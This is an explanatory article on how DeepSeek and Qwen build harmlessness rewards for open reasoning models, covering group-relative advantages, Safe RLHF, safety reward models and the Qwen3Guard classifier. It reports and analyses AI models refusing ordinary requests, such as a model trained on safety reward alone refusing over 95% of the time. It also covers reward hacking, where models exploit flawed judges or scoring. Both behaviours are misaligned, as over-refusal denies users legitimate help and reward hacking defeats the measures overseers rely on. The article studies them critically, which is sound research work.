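# Harmlessness rewards in the training of Chinese open reasoning models

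## Rewards, reasoning traces and refusals

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, train such models and publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a scorer grades the model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A harmlessness reward is a score that goes up when the scorer judges a response safe. DeepSeek and Qwen are among the few developers that have explained in detail how they compute theirs.

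### What comes with open weights

DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify it with few restrictions. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run them, but the download does not include the risk control system that DeepSeek uses on its own hosted service. According to the company's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this system compares each user query with a list of keywords, sends flagged conversations to a second model for review against written safety standards, and retracts the answer if the review finds a breach. The paper includes the review prompt and recommends that other companies running the model build a similar system, though they are not obliged to.

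DeepSeek gave the model 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the responses. GPT-4o judged 25.2% of them unsafe without the risk control system and 8.5% with it, though the filtered service also refuses far more often. DeepSeek used its own questions and chose the judge, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the unfiltered rate is clearly the relevant one for someone running the weights at home. A filter can partly make up for weak safety training in a hosted model, but safety training is the only protection a developer can include with downloaded weights, and DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning can compromise it.

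### From a score to a changed model

During training, the model generates several responses to each prompt, which differ because it picks each word with some randomness. A scorer gives each response a number, and the algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the responses that scored well more likely and the others less likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned its reasoning from reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps.

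How hard should the algorithm push on each response? DeepSeek's answer, which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name group relative policy optimisation, is to compare each response with its siblings. If a prompt has responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

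Suppose a safety judge scores four responses 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe response gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, about +0.58, and the unsafe one gets −0.75 / 0.43, about −1.73. DeepSeek doesn't specify which version of the standard deviation it uses. The version that divides by three instead of four gives +0.5 and −1.5, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. The algorithm weights each response's contribution to the update by its advantage, limits how much any one update can gain from a big change, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

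Older methods trained a second network, often about as big as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. Using the group average instead saves a lot of memory, but it has side effects that matter for safety, because only differences in reward within the group count. If all four responses get a 1, or all four get a 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, however bad the responses were. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does.) A lone failure, however, gets a large advantage in the negative direction. With 15 safe responses and one unsafe one, the unsafe one's advantage is about −3.87, compared with −1 in an even split. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this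 as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses agree.

### Why safety needs a judge

Training with rewards requires a scorer, which for mathematics can be a few lines of code. DeepSeek gave the model a reward of 1 if its final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. It excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine.

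*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of answer checkers in mathematical training, found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, and that the problem gets worse as models get stronger. This error is fairly benign, because a model that loses a point for writing a correct answer in an odd format can learn little from the penalty except to use the usual format.

Safety has no reference answer to match. Keyword rules can't distinguish a recipe for poison from a warning about it, and they are easy to game. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes training a model to label content and explain its labels. A reward based on matching keywords rose to nearly 1.0 within the first few training steps, although the explanations hadn't become truly consistent with the labels. A language model judge gave a stricter signal. The task was coherence rather than harmlessness, but there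 is no obvious reason keywords would do better on harmlessness.

Developers train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. They can train it on pairs of responses, with a verdict on which is better, or on single responses labelled safe or unsafe. For pairs, they usually assume that the probability of preferring response A to response B is $\sigma(R(A) - R(B))$, where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point higher is then preferred about 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's training used pairs for helpfulness and single labelled responses for safety. Qwen took its score from a guard classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe and usually serves as a filter.

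A trained judge only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding where the approximation fails. In reward hacking, the reward rises but the quality it was supposed to measure doesn't. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising during training while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) traces such failures to judges that respond to features that merely correlate with quality, such as length and flattery. A safety judge could easily have a similar weakness for disclaimers. DeepSeek seems to have had this in mind when it wrote the review prompt for its hosted filter, where it tells the reviewing model to count unsafe content as a violation even when it comes with a disclaimer.

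Replacing the judge with a rule wouldn't eliminate the problem either. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models multi-step tasks with tools and counted how often they exploited the scoring. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, did so in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, even though R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards. The benchmark paper calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that quotes the two rates, calls the comparison "suggestive", which seems more accurate because DeepSeek-V3 had also been through some reinforcement learning and the two models differ in other parts of their training.

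### Traces, answers and four kinds of response

A reasoning model responds with a reasoning trace, enclosed in tags that mark it as thinking, followed by a final answer, which DeepSeek calls the summary. A scorer can assess either part or both, and the choice matters because the two can conflict.

A user might write, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to keep it quiet?" An unsafe answer names a sedative and a dose. A refusal says only that the assistant can't help with that. A safe completion warns that medicating someone else's dog could kill it, then suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and calling the local authority. If the user had only asked what to do about the barking, the request would be harmless and the same refusal would be an over-refusal. Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the request, so a refusal rate means very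 little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

A model could work out a suitable sedative in its reasoning trace and then refuse the request in its answer. A harmlessness score based only on the answer would not penalize the reasoning.

DeepSeek's own safety test sorts responses into unsafe, safe and rejection. To count as safe, a response has to engage with the question, acknowledge the risk and offer appropriate cautions. DeepSeek treats a rejection as an intermediate state between safe and unsafe because it considers a useful warning better than silence. Its paper also reports XSTest scores taken from HELM, an independent evaluation platform. XSTest is a public benchmark that checks for both unsafe replies and needless refusals of legitimate questions.

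*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, makes the fullest case for safe completions, arguing that training a model to refuse makes it brittle. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. In their view, the model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent when it should have judged the content of its own output. Their alternative scores only the final answer, rating helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ between 0 and 1, and uses the product $h \cdot s$ as the reward. A fully unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because $h$ is low. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training work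 that has also moved towards refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### Why a reward for safety alone favours refusing

Suppose a developer doesn't reward helpfulness and gives a reward of 1 to any response the judge labels safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal is about as safe as a response can be, so it almost always gets 1. A careful, informative answer can also get 1, but sometimes it will include one detail too many or the judge will misread it. If that happens one time in ten, the careful answer averages 0.9, compared with about 1 for the refusal.

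With group-relative advantages, a careful answer can never score higher than a refusal. In a group of one careful answer and three refusals, if the judge passes the answer, all four responses have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model towards answering. If the judge fails it, the careful answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the refusals get +0.58 each.

Models trained only on a harmlessness reward do sometimes learn to refuse nearly everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that Qwen trained with its guard classifier's verdict as the only reward. The model refused more than 95% of the time on a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes several models trained on a guard model's feedback alone. The small one collapsed into refusing nearly everything, but the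 larger ones improved without a separate reward for helpfulness, at least according to a language-model judge. The paper attributes the small model's collapse to a lack of capacity. That may be right, but the incentive to refuse exists at every size, so it would be risky to assume that a model won't learn to do it.

### Safe RLHF

The conflict between the two goals was familiar well before reasoning models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people originally chose which of two responses they preferred overall, and developers trained one reward model on those choices. Some developers, including Meta with Llama 2, then split the score into parts and combined them with weights chosen by hand.

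Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, took a different route at Peking University. They asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions made them easier to answer: annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference. From the rankings the team trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, with the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Training then solves

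$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $d$ a setting that makes the limit tighter or looser. In practice the algorithm maximises $R - \lambda C$ and keeps adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. When average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the model is comfortably within the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and there is little left to gain from being even more harmless. This goes straight at the refusal problem, because a refusal satisfies the constraint but scores badly on $R$, so a helpful answer that also satisfies it wins.

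Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 to test whether the moving multiplier was useful. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared the responses. Over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small model with few safeguards, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own evaluation prompts, while human ratings of helpfulness rose. The later rounds also added new attack prompts and annotations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

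Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless, but found that difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead. This is a weakness, because many very harmless responses can make up for a few harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version whose guarantee holds with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists further variants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Alpaca-7B wrote no separate reasoning trace, so Dai and colleagues never had to decide whether to include one in the cost model's input.

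## Training a separate safety reward model: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, unlike Alpaca-7B, writes a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of words, so DeepSeek had to decide which parts of a response to score. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and gave the trace only to the safety model. DeepSeek also departed from Safe RLHF by giving no training prompt both scores, which probably matters just as much.

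### Where the safety reward comes in

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to continue text but hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company describes four stages of further training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek used a few thousand long reasoning traces in readable prose.
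2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science and logic, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. A fresh round of supervised fine-tuning, again starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, on about 800,000 examples. The model from the second stage wrote most of them.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which mixes reasoning problems with general prompts.

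DeepSeek used the harmlessness reward only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, when it introduced the general prompts and both reward models.

### Training the two reward models

To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judge which response in a pair was better. DeepSeek prompted V3 to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and then consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant and concise. V3 then gave one of five verdicts, ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Because a model can favour a response for its position, DeepSeek collected four verdicts on each pair with the order shuffled, averaged them, and dropped the pairs without a clear winner. It also kept the winning and losing responses at similar lengths overall, so that the reward model couldn't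 just learn to prefer longer answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

The judging prompt doesn't mention harm. DeepSeek left judging harm to the safety model, which it trained on 106,000 prompts, each paired with a model-written response labeled safe or unsafe. The labels follow safety guidelines that DeepSeek hasn't published. The guidelines may resemble the eleven standards in the review prompt for its hosted filter, but DeepSeek doesn't say so, and it doesn't say whether people or a model assigned the labels.

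The two kinds of label lead to two kinds of training. DeepSeek calls its helpfulness training pairwise and its safety training pointwise, without printing the loss functions, the quantities that training tries to make small. The usual choices are

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

when A is the better response, and

$$L_{\text{point}} = -\,y \log \sigma(S) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big)$$

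where $S$ is the safety score and $y$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A pairwise score means something only in comparison with another score: adding ten to every $R$ would leave the loss unchanged. A pointwise score has a fixed meaning. If $S$ is 0, the model considers the response equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and if $S$ is 2, it puts the probability of safe at about 88%.

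Pointwise training suits safety because developers want to know whether a response is acceptable, and learning only that it is the less dangerous of two bad responses is little help. But a binary label can't show that one safe response is better than another. If a bare refusal and a careful warning are both labeled "safe", a reward model that predicts the labels perfectly will score them the same.

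| | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of responses | 106,000 single responses |
| Label | Which response DeepSeek-V3 prefers | Safe or unsafe |
| Part of the response it scores | Final answer | Reasoning trace and final answer |
| Prompts that receive its reward | Helpfulness dataset | Safety dataset |

### What each model reads

DeepSeek says it scores helpfulness on the final answer alone to focus the assessment on what is useful and relevant to the user, and to minimize interference with the underlying reasoning. It says it scores harmlessness on the whole response to find and reduce risks, biases and harmful content that arise at any point during generation.

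In the example of the neighbour's barking dog, the model might list three sedatives with doses in its trace and then decline. DeepSeek's safety model scores the trace along with the answer, so it can give this response a low score. Another response to the same prompt that declines without working out the doses should score higher, and training will shift the model towards it.

The helpfulness reward also affects the reasoning trace, even though the helpfulness model scores only the final answer. DeepSeek's algorithm computes one advantage for each response and applies it to the whole text, including the trace. When an answer scores well, the reasoning before it also becomes more likely, whatever its content. "Minimizing interference" is therefore an accurate phrase, because excluding the trace from scoring removes any direct reward for making it look good, but the indirect influence remains.

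Safety scores would seem to risk interfering with the reasoning too. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it accepted that risk, and researchers disagree about whether developers should.

### One reward per prompt

DeepSeek writes the reward for the second stage of reinforcement learning as a sum:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

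The reasoning term is the rule-based check for mathematics, code and the like. The language term is the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. The general term is

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{general}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reward model}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

where the format reward checks that the model has put its thinking between the right tags.

It would be easy to assume that the reward-model term combines helpfulness and safety. In fact, DeepSeek assigns each general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and the responses get only the reward that goes with that dataset:

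$$\text{Reward}_{\text{reward model}} = \begin{cases} \text{RM}_{\text{helpful}} & \text{for a prompt in the helpfulness dataset} \\ \text{RM}_{\text{safety}} & \text{for a prompt in the safety dataset} \end{cases}$$

(DeepSeek's own equation gives the helpfulness model two responses as input and the safety model one. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and the helpfulness model does have an output that predicts a single score, so the equation probably describes how DeepSeek trained the model.)

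With this arrangement, nobody has to choose how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm, a problem that Dai and colleagues solved with a multiplier that changes during training. The two scores are never combined, so their scales don't need to match. Group-relative advantages also help, because the same reward model scores every response in a group.

The drawback is that, on a safety prompt, DeepSeek's published formula doesn't reward a safe completion more than a refusal. A refusal in the correct format and language, with a clean reasoning trace, can earn the maximum reward. By contrast, Safe RLHF and OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety both penalize a refusal for its low helpfulness score.

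The algorithm can make this worse by magnifying tiny differences in score. Suppose the model gives three refusals and one careful safe completion to the dog question, and the safety model scores the refusals 0.99 and the completion 0.97, because a longer answer about sedatives contains slightly more that might be classified as unsafe. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the safe completion gets −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so these are the same advantages that three safe responses and one plainly unsafe one would get from a judge that scores only 1 or 0.

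In a real group, differences in the language reward could easily outweigh a gap of 0.02. The safety model might also score warnings higher than refusals, and training would then favor warnings. DeepSeek's unpublished guidelines could also have counted some unhelpful refusals as unsafe. But the company doesn't describe anything in the reward that favors warnings over rejections, the way its safety tests do.

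Some pressure against refusing comes from the rest of the training mix. A refusal to write a poem should score very low under the helpfulness model, and a refusal to solve an equation earns no accuracy reward. This teaches the model to answer ordinary requests, but much less about choosing between refusing a risky request and answering it with care. The separation can also let harmful responses go unpenalized. If a dangerous request ends up in the helpfulness dataset, the safety model never scores the responses to it, and the helpfulness model learned from a judge that wasn't told to consider harm.

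### Signs of over-refusal

The released DeepSeek-R1 weights seldom refuse DeepSeek's own safety questions, despite the incentive to do so. But there is some evidence that safety training made the model refuse too much elsewhere. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions on obscure subjects, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the gap mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain queries after safety reinforcement learning, and said R1 could score over 70% without that training.

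Taken at face value, DeepSeek's explanation means that safety training lowered the model's score on a test of factual knowledge by more than six percentage points. DeepSeek didn't say which questions the model refused or how it arrived at the figure of 70%. The later version of the paper omits the explanation from its discussion of the same results, but it reports that the checkpoint just before the second stage of reinforcement learning scored 66.9%, so the score fell by 3.2 points over that stage. The stage also included helpfulness training and more reasoning practice, so the drop doesn't show the effect of the safety reward alone, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's original explanation.

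### Why only 400 steps

DeepSeek didn't use trained reward models for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the grounds that a model can exploit them in large-scale training and that retraining them takes extra computing power. It also gave up on process reward models, which grade a solution step by step, partly because it found that they led to reward hacking. For DeepSeek-R1, it did use trained reward models on general prompts, since no rule can check whether, for example, a letter of condolence is any good. It kept this part of the training short, explaining that more steps with preference rewards may lead to reward hacking.

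A chart of the training run shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek attributes this to the language model exploiting systematic errors in the reward model, and says the damage shows up on tasks that need complex reasoning.

That is plausible, but the chart is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Codeforces measures programming, which the helpfulness model was never supposed to judge. Training on letter-writing and role-play might reduce a model's programming skill even with a perfect reward model, because the new training overwrites some of the old. To show reward hacking more directly, DeepSeek would need to show that people liked the responses less as the reward rose. Either explanation would still be a good reason to stop training early.

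The chart covers only the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek published nothing comparable for the safety reward model, so outsiders cannot tell whether longer safety training would have made R1 safer, made it refuse more, or led it to exploit the safety reward model in some other way. Because DeepSeek introduced both reward models into training at the same time, a problem observed with the helpfulness reward also limited the time available for safety training.

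### How much safety training the model received

DeepSeek doesn't report how many safety prompts the model saw during those 400 steps, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Each step in the first stage of reinforcement learning used 32 questions, and the second stage kept most of the same settings. If it kept that number, the last 400 steps involved at most 12,800 draws from the pool of prompts.

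The number of safety prompts drawn depends on how DeepSeek sampled its datasets, and the simplest assumption is that it sampled each in proportion to its size. DeepSeek's table of training data lists 26,000 mathematics prompts, 17,000 coding prompts, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general prompts, or 146,000 in total. If the general prompts include the 12,000 harmlessness prompts, the harmlessness prompts make up 8.2% of the pool, or about 1,050 draws. If they are additional, they make up 7.6%, or about 970 draws. DeepSeek also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems that don't seem to be in the table, and including them lowers the second estimate to about 925.

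So DeepSeek-R1 was probably trained on around 1,000 safety prompts, or two or three per step, and the safety reward model scored roughly 15,000 to 17,000 responses. On these assumptions, the safety prompts used would be fewer than one in ten of the harmlessness prompts DeepSeek had collected, and only about 2% of all the prompts in the 1,700-step stage.

This estimate could easily be wrong about the sampling, since DeepSeek may have deliberately drawn safety prompts more often. If the last 400 steps used only general prompts, for example, the figure would be about 2,000 to 2,300. But even that is small compared with the 106,000 labelled responses used to train the safety reward model. DeepSeek put most of its effort into building the reward model, and trained R1 against it fairly briefly.

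### What DeepSeek disclosed, and when

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* covers all of this in one paragraph. That paragraph explains what each reward model evaluates and why, and mentions that DeepSeek built on the preference data and prompts from DeepSeek-V3. It omits the sizes of the two datasets, the equations, the separation of safety and helpfulness prompts, and the number of steps.

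Most of the detail came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with long supplementary documents on the training data, the reward hacking chart and the safety tests. By then, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Anyone who built on the weights in the first eight months after their release had very little information about how DeepSeek had trained them for safety. DeepSeek added the same material to its original preprint in January 2026.

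It is unclear how many prompts DeepSeek used. Its table lists 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness together, but the accompanying text gives 66,000 questions for helpfulness and another 12,000 for harmlessness. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* contains the same mismatch, so peer review didn't correct it, and neither did the 2026 update. The passage with the higher count also describes both reward models as trained on ranked responses, but DeepSeek says elsewhere that the safety model was trained on single responses labeled safe or unsafe. The second account is probably correct, because it is more specific and includes an equation.

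It is also unclear how well the safety model handles long responses, because DeepSeek hasn't reported its accuracy at any length. DeepSeek limited the text in reward-model training to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but set no limit when the reward models scored responses. During reinforcement learning, R1's responses could run to 32,768 tokens, four times the training limit. This shouldn't affect the helpfulness model much, because it reads only the final answer, and R1's final answers averaged 689 tokens on one test of open-ended requests. The safety model reads the reasoning trace as well. The general examples in DeepSeek's supervised data averaged about 1,420 tokens, so a typical safety response would probably fit within the limit. A very long response could exceed anything the safety model was trained on, and there is no published evidence that the model would detect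 harmful material near the end.

The biggest gap is that DeepSeek never compared a model trained with safety scores on the whole response with an otherwise identical model scored on the answer alone. It did run this kind of test for the language reward, training a small model with and without it, and found that the reward kept the trace in one language but made coding slightly worse. For safety, the closest evidence is a set of benchmark results for the finished R1 with its trace hidden from the evaluator, which doesn't test the effect of training differently. Scoring the whole response may well have been a good decision, but DeepSeek's paper doesn't provide enough evidence to tell.

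### The distilled models

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They are distilled models, meaning that they learned by imitating text from a larger model. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family for two or three passes over its 800,000 examples. It didn't apply reinforcement learning to them, so neither reward model scored their responses during training.

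The distilled models probably did not pick up R1's safety training from the examples they were trained on. DeepSeek describes R1 as the teacher that generated the data, but the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples came from the model at the end of the first stage of reinforcement learning, before DeepSeek added the safety reward. DeepSeek filtered them for correct answers and readable traces, and mentions no filter for safety. The other 200,000 or so came from the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline and cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. R1 itself was trained on the same 800,000 examples before its safety training began, so the distilled models correspond to an earlier version of R1.

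The small models distilled from R1 may have had some safety training. DeepSeek trained them partly on fine-tuning data reused from DeepSeek-V3, which could include examples of declining harmful requests, though DeepSeek doesn't list safety among the data's categories. The 70-billion-parameter model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety, and may have kept some of the effects of that training. The other five started from models without such training. People who use a distilled model because the full R1 is too large for their computer get much of R1's style of reasoning but none of the direct effect of its harmlessness reward.

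With these models, DeepSeek aimed only to show how well distillation transfers reasoning. It reported that adding reinforcement learning improved them significantly, but left that work to other researchers.

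## Building a guard classifier to score responses: Qwen3Guard

Qwen's team published a safety policy and the weights for Qwen3Guard, the guard classifier that later supplied its harmlessness reward, whereas DeepSeek kept its safety reward model and labelling guidelines private. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard under the Apache 2.0 licence, run it on their own examples and look for mistakes that a model in training might learn to exploit.

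Qwen built two versions of Qwen3Guard, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a response token by token while another model is still writing it. Qwen3Guard-Gen checks the finished text, and Qwen suggests in its announcement using this version to label and filter datasets and as a reward for safety training. Qwen took its own reward from the 4-billion-parameter Gen model.

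Gen is an ordinary language model that Qwen fine-tuned to read a conversation and write three lines about the last response: whether it is safe, unsafe or controversial, which categories of harm it falls under, and whether it is a refusal. In the model card's example, a user asks how to make a bomb and gets a polite refusal, which Gen labels "Safe", with no categories and "Yes" for refusal. DeepSeek's safe-or-unsafe labels don't distinguish a refusal from a helpful warning. With Qwen's refusal line, a developer can reward safety and still penalize refusing.

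### The written policy

The policy has eight categories for responses: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright violation. A ninth, jailbreaking, applies only to what the user writes. Some categories are very broad. Violence includes depictions as well as instructions, and unethical acts include insults and stereotypes. A model that learns from this policy could easily become cautious about writing a thriller or a rude joke.

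The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "politically sensitive topics" as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures, where these could deceive the public or harm society. By that definition, a truthful account of a sensitive event is safe, even though the name suggests that whole subjects are off limits.

It is hard to tell whether the classifier follows the definition. The instructions it receives with each conversation list the categories by name only, so it has to learn their meaning from its training labels. On Qwen's in-house Chinese test set of 4,038 responses on political topics, half of them harmful, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 90.3 out of 100 at its stricter setting, and the best of seven earlier guards scored 46.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses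 that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that are flagged). A gap that large suggests that Qwen's labels follow a standard that other developers don't share. Qwen prints no examples from the set, so readers can't check whether that standard covers only falsehoods or something wider. Either way, developers who use Qwen3Guard as a reward train their own models towards that standard.

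### 1.19 million samples

Qwen trained the classifier on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, about 59% of them responses and the rest prompts. About 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English. Qwen machine-translated material into 15 other languages because safety data is scarce in most of them.

Qwen wrote the prompts by having language models expand on seed examples for each category. It also made pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

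Harmful responses are harder to collect, because chat models with safety training rarely write them. Qwen got them from base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which haven't had that training. This is sensible, but if most of the safe responses come from chat models and most of the unsafe ones from base models, a classifier can do well just by recognizing the style of the source. Qwen made matched pairs of prompts but doesn't describe doing the same for responses.

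It also collected responses with reasoning traces from its own QwQ and Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1, and R1's distilled versions. Traces are long and untidy, and a model may mention a sedative in one while working out why the user shouldn't have it. A classifier trained only on finished answers could easily misjudge traces, which would matter a great deal if the reward covered them.

Several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, then voted on labels for the remaining data. Qwen used a small set of human-labelled samples to decide how to combine the votes, and reports an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it does much less to remove mistakes that all the Qwen models share.

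### How Qwen made the "controversial" label

Developers disagree about where safe ends and unsafe begins, and Qwen wanted a third label for the disputed cases. Its data contained few examples of them, so it produced the labels with classifiers:

1. Qwen split the training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. It trained two classifiers on half A. By changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, it made one strict and the other loose.
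3. It ran both classifiers on half B. If they agreed, the sample got the label they agreed on. If they disagreed, it became "controversial".
4. It swapped the halves and did the same for A.

Training on one half and labelling the other stops the classifiers from simply repeating labels they have memorized.

The ratio matters because a classifier learns how common each label is. In the ideal case, multiplying the number of safe examples by $k$ changes the odds that the classifier assigns to a sample like this:

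$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{safe})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{unsafe})} = k \cdot \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

A classifier trained on balanced data might give a response a 40% probability of being safe. Doubling the number of safe training examples raises that to 57% and changes the label to "safe", while doubling the unsafe examples instead lowers it to 25% and leaves the label "unsafe". Because these two labels differ, the response counts as controversial. With these ratios, the same is true of any response to which the balanced classifier gives a probability between one third and two thirds. Qwen tuned its real ratios on validation data and doesn't publish them.

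Qwen's description of this step contradicts itself. Qwen reports that doubling the safe examples made a classifier more permissive, which agrees with the arithmetic, but then says it trained the strict classifier on extra safe examples and the loose one on extra unsafe examples. It probably swapped the two descriptions. This doesn't affect the controversial labels, since a disagreement counts as controversial whichever classifier is the strict one. But someone who followed the text to build a strict classifier would probably get a loose one.

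A more serious concern is that the "controversial" label won't always fit Qwen's definition, which is content whose harmfulness depends on context or that applications might have different rules for. The procedure finds samples close to a classifier's boundary, without asking people whether they disagree about them. Some of these samples will be matters of real dispute, but others will just be confusing, such as a rambling trace or an awkward translation.

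Still, the "controversial" label seems to help. Qwen trained the 4-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the F1 on reasoning traces rose from 77.1 without the label to 82.5 with it, when "controversial" counted as unsafe. A final round of relabelling, with the larger Qwen3-32B as teacher, raised the F1 to 84.0.

### Strict and loose modes

A developer who needs a yes-or-no verdict can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores higher depends on the dataset. The 4-billion-parameter classifier scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode on prompts from Aegis, a dataset with strict labels. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, it scores 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The gap between modes is mostly smaller for responses, which are what a harmlessness reward usually scores.

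When the classifier is used as a reward, the mode determines which responses are penalized. Suppose someone asks how to quieten a neighbour's dog, and the model replies that vets sometimes prescribe sedatives, names two, and gives no doses. If the classifier labels this reply controversial, strict mode penalizes it as it would a reply with full dosing instructions, which encourages the model to drop the subject or refuse. Loose mode doesn't penalize the reply, but it also lets a model get the full safety reward by moving its answers from unsafe to controversial. Qwen used strict mode in the simpler of its two reward formulas.

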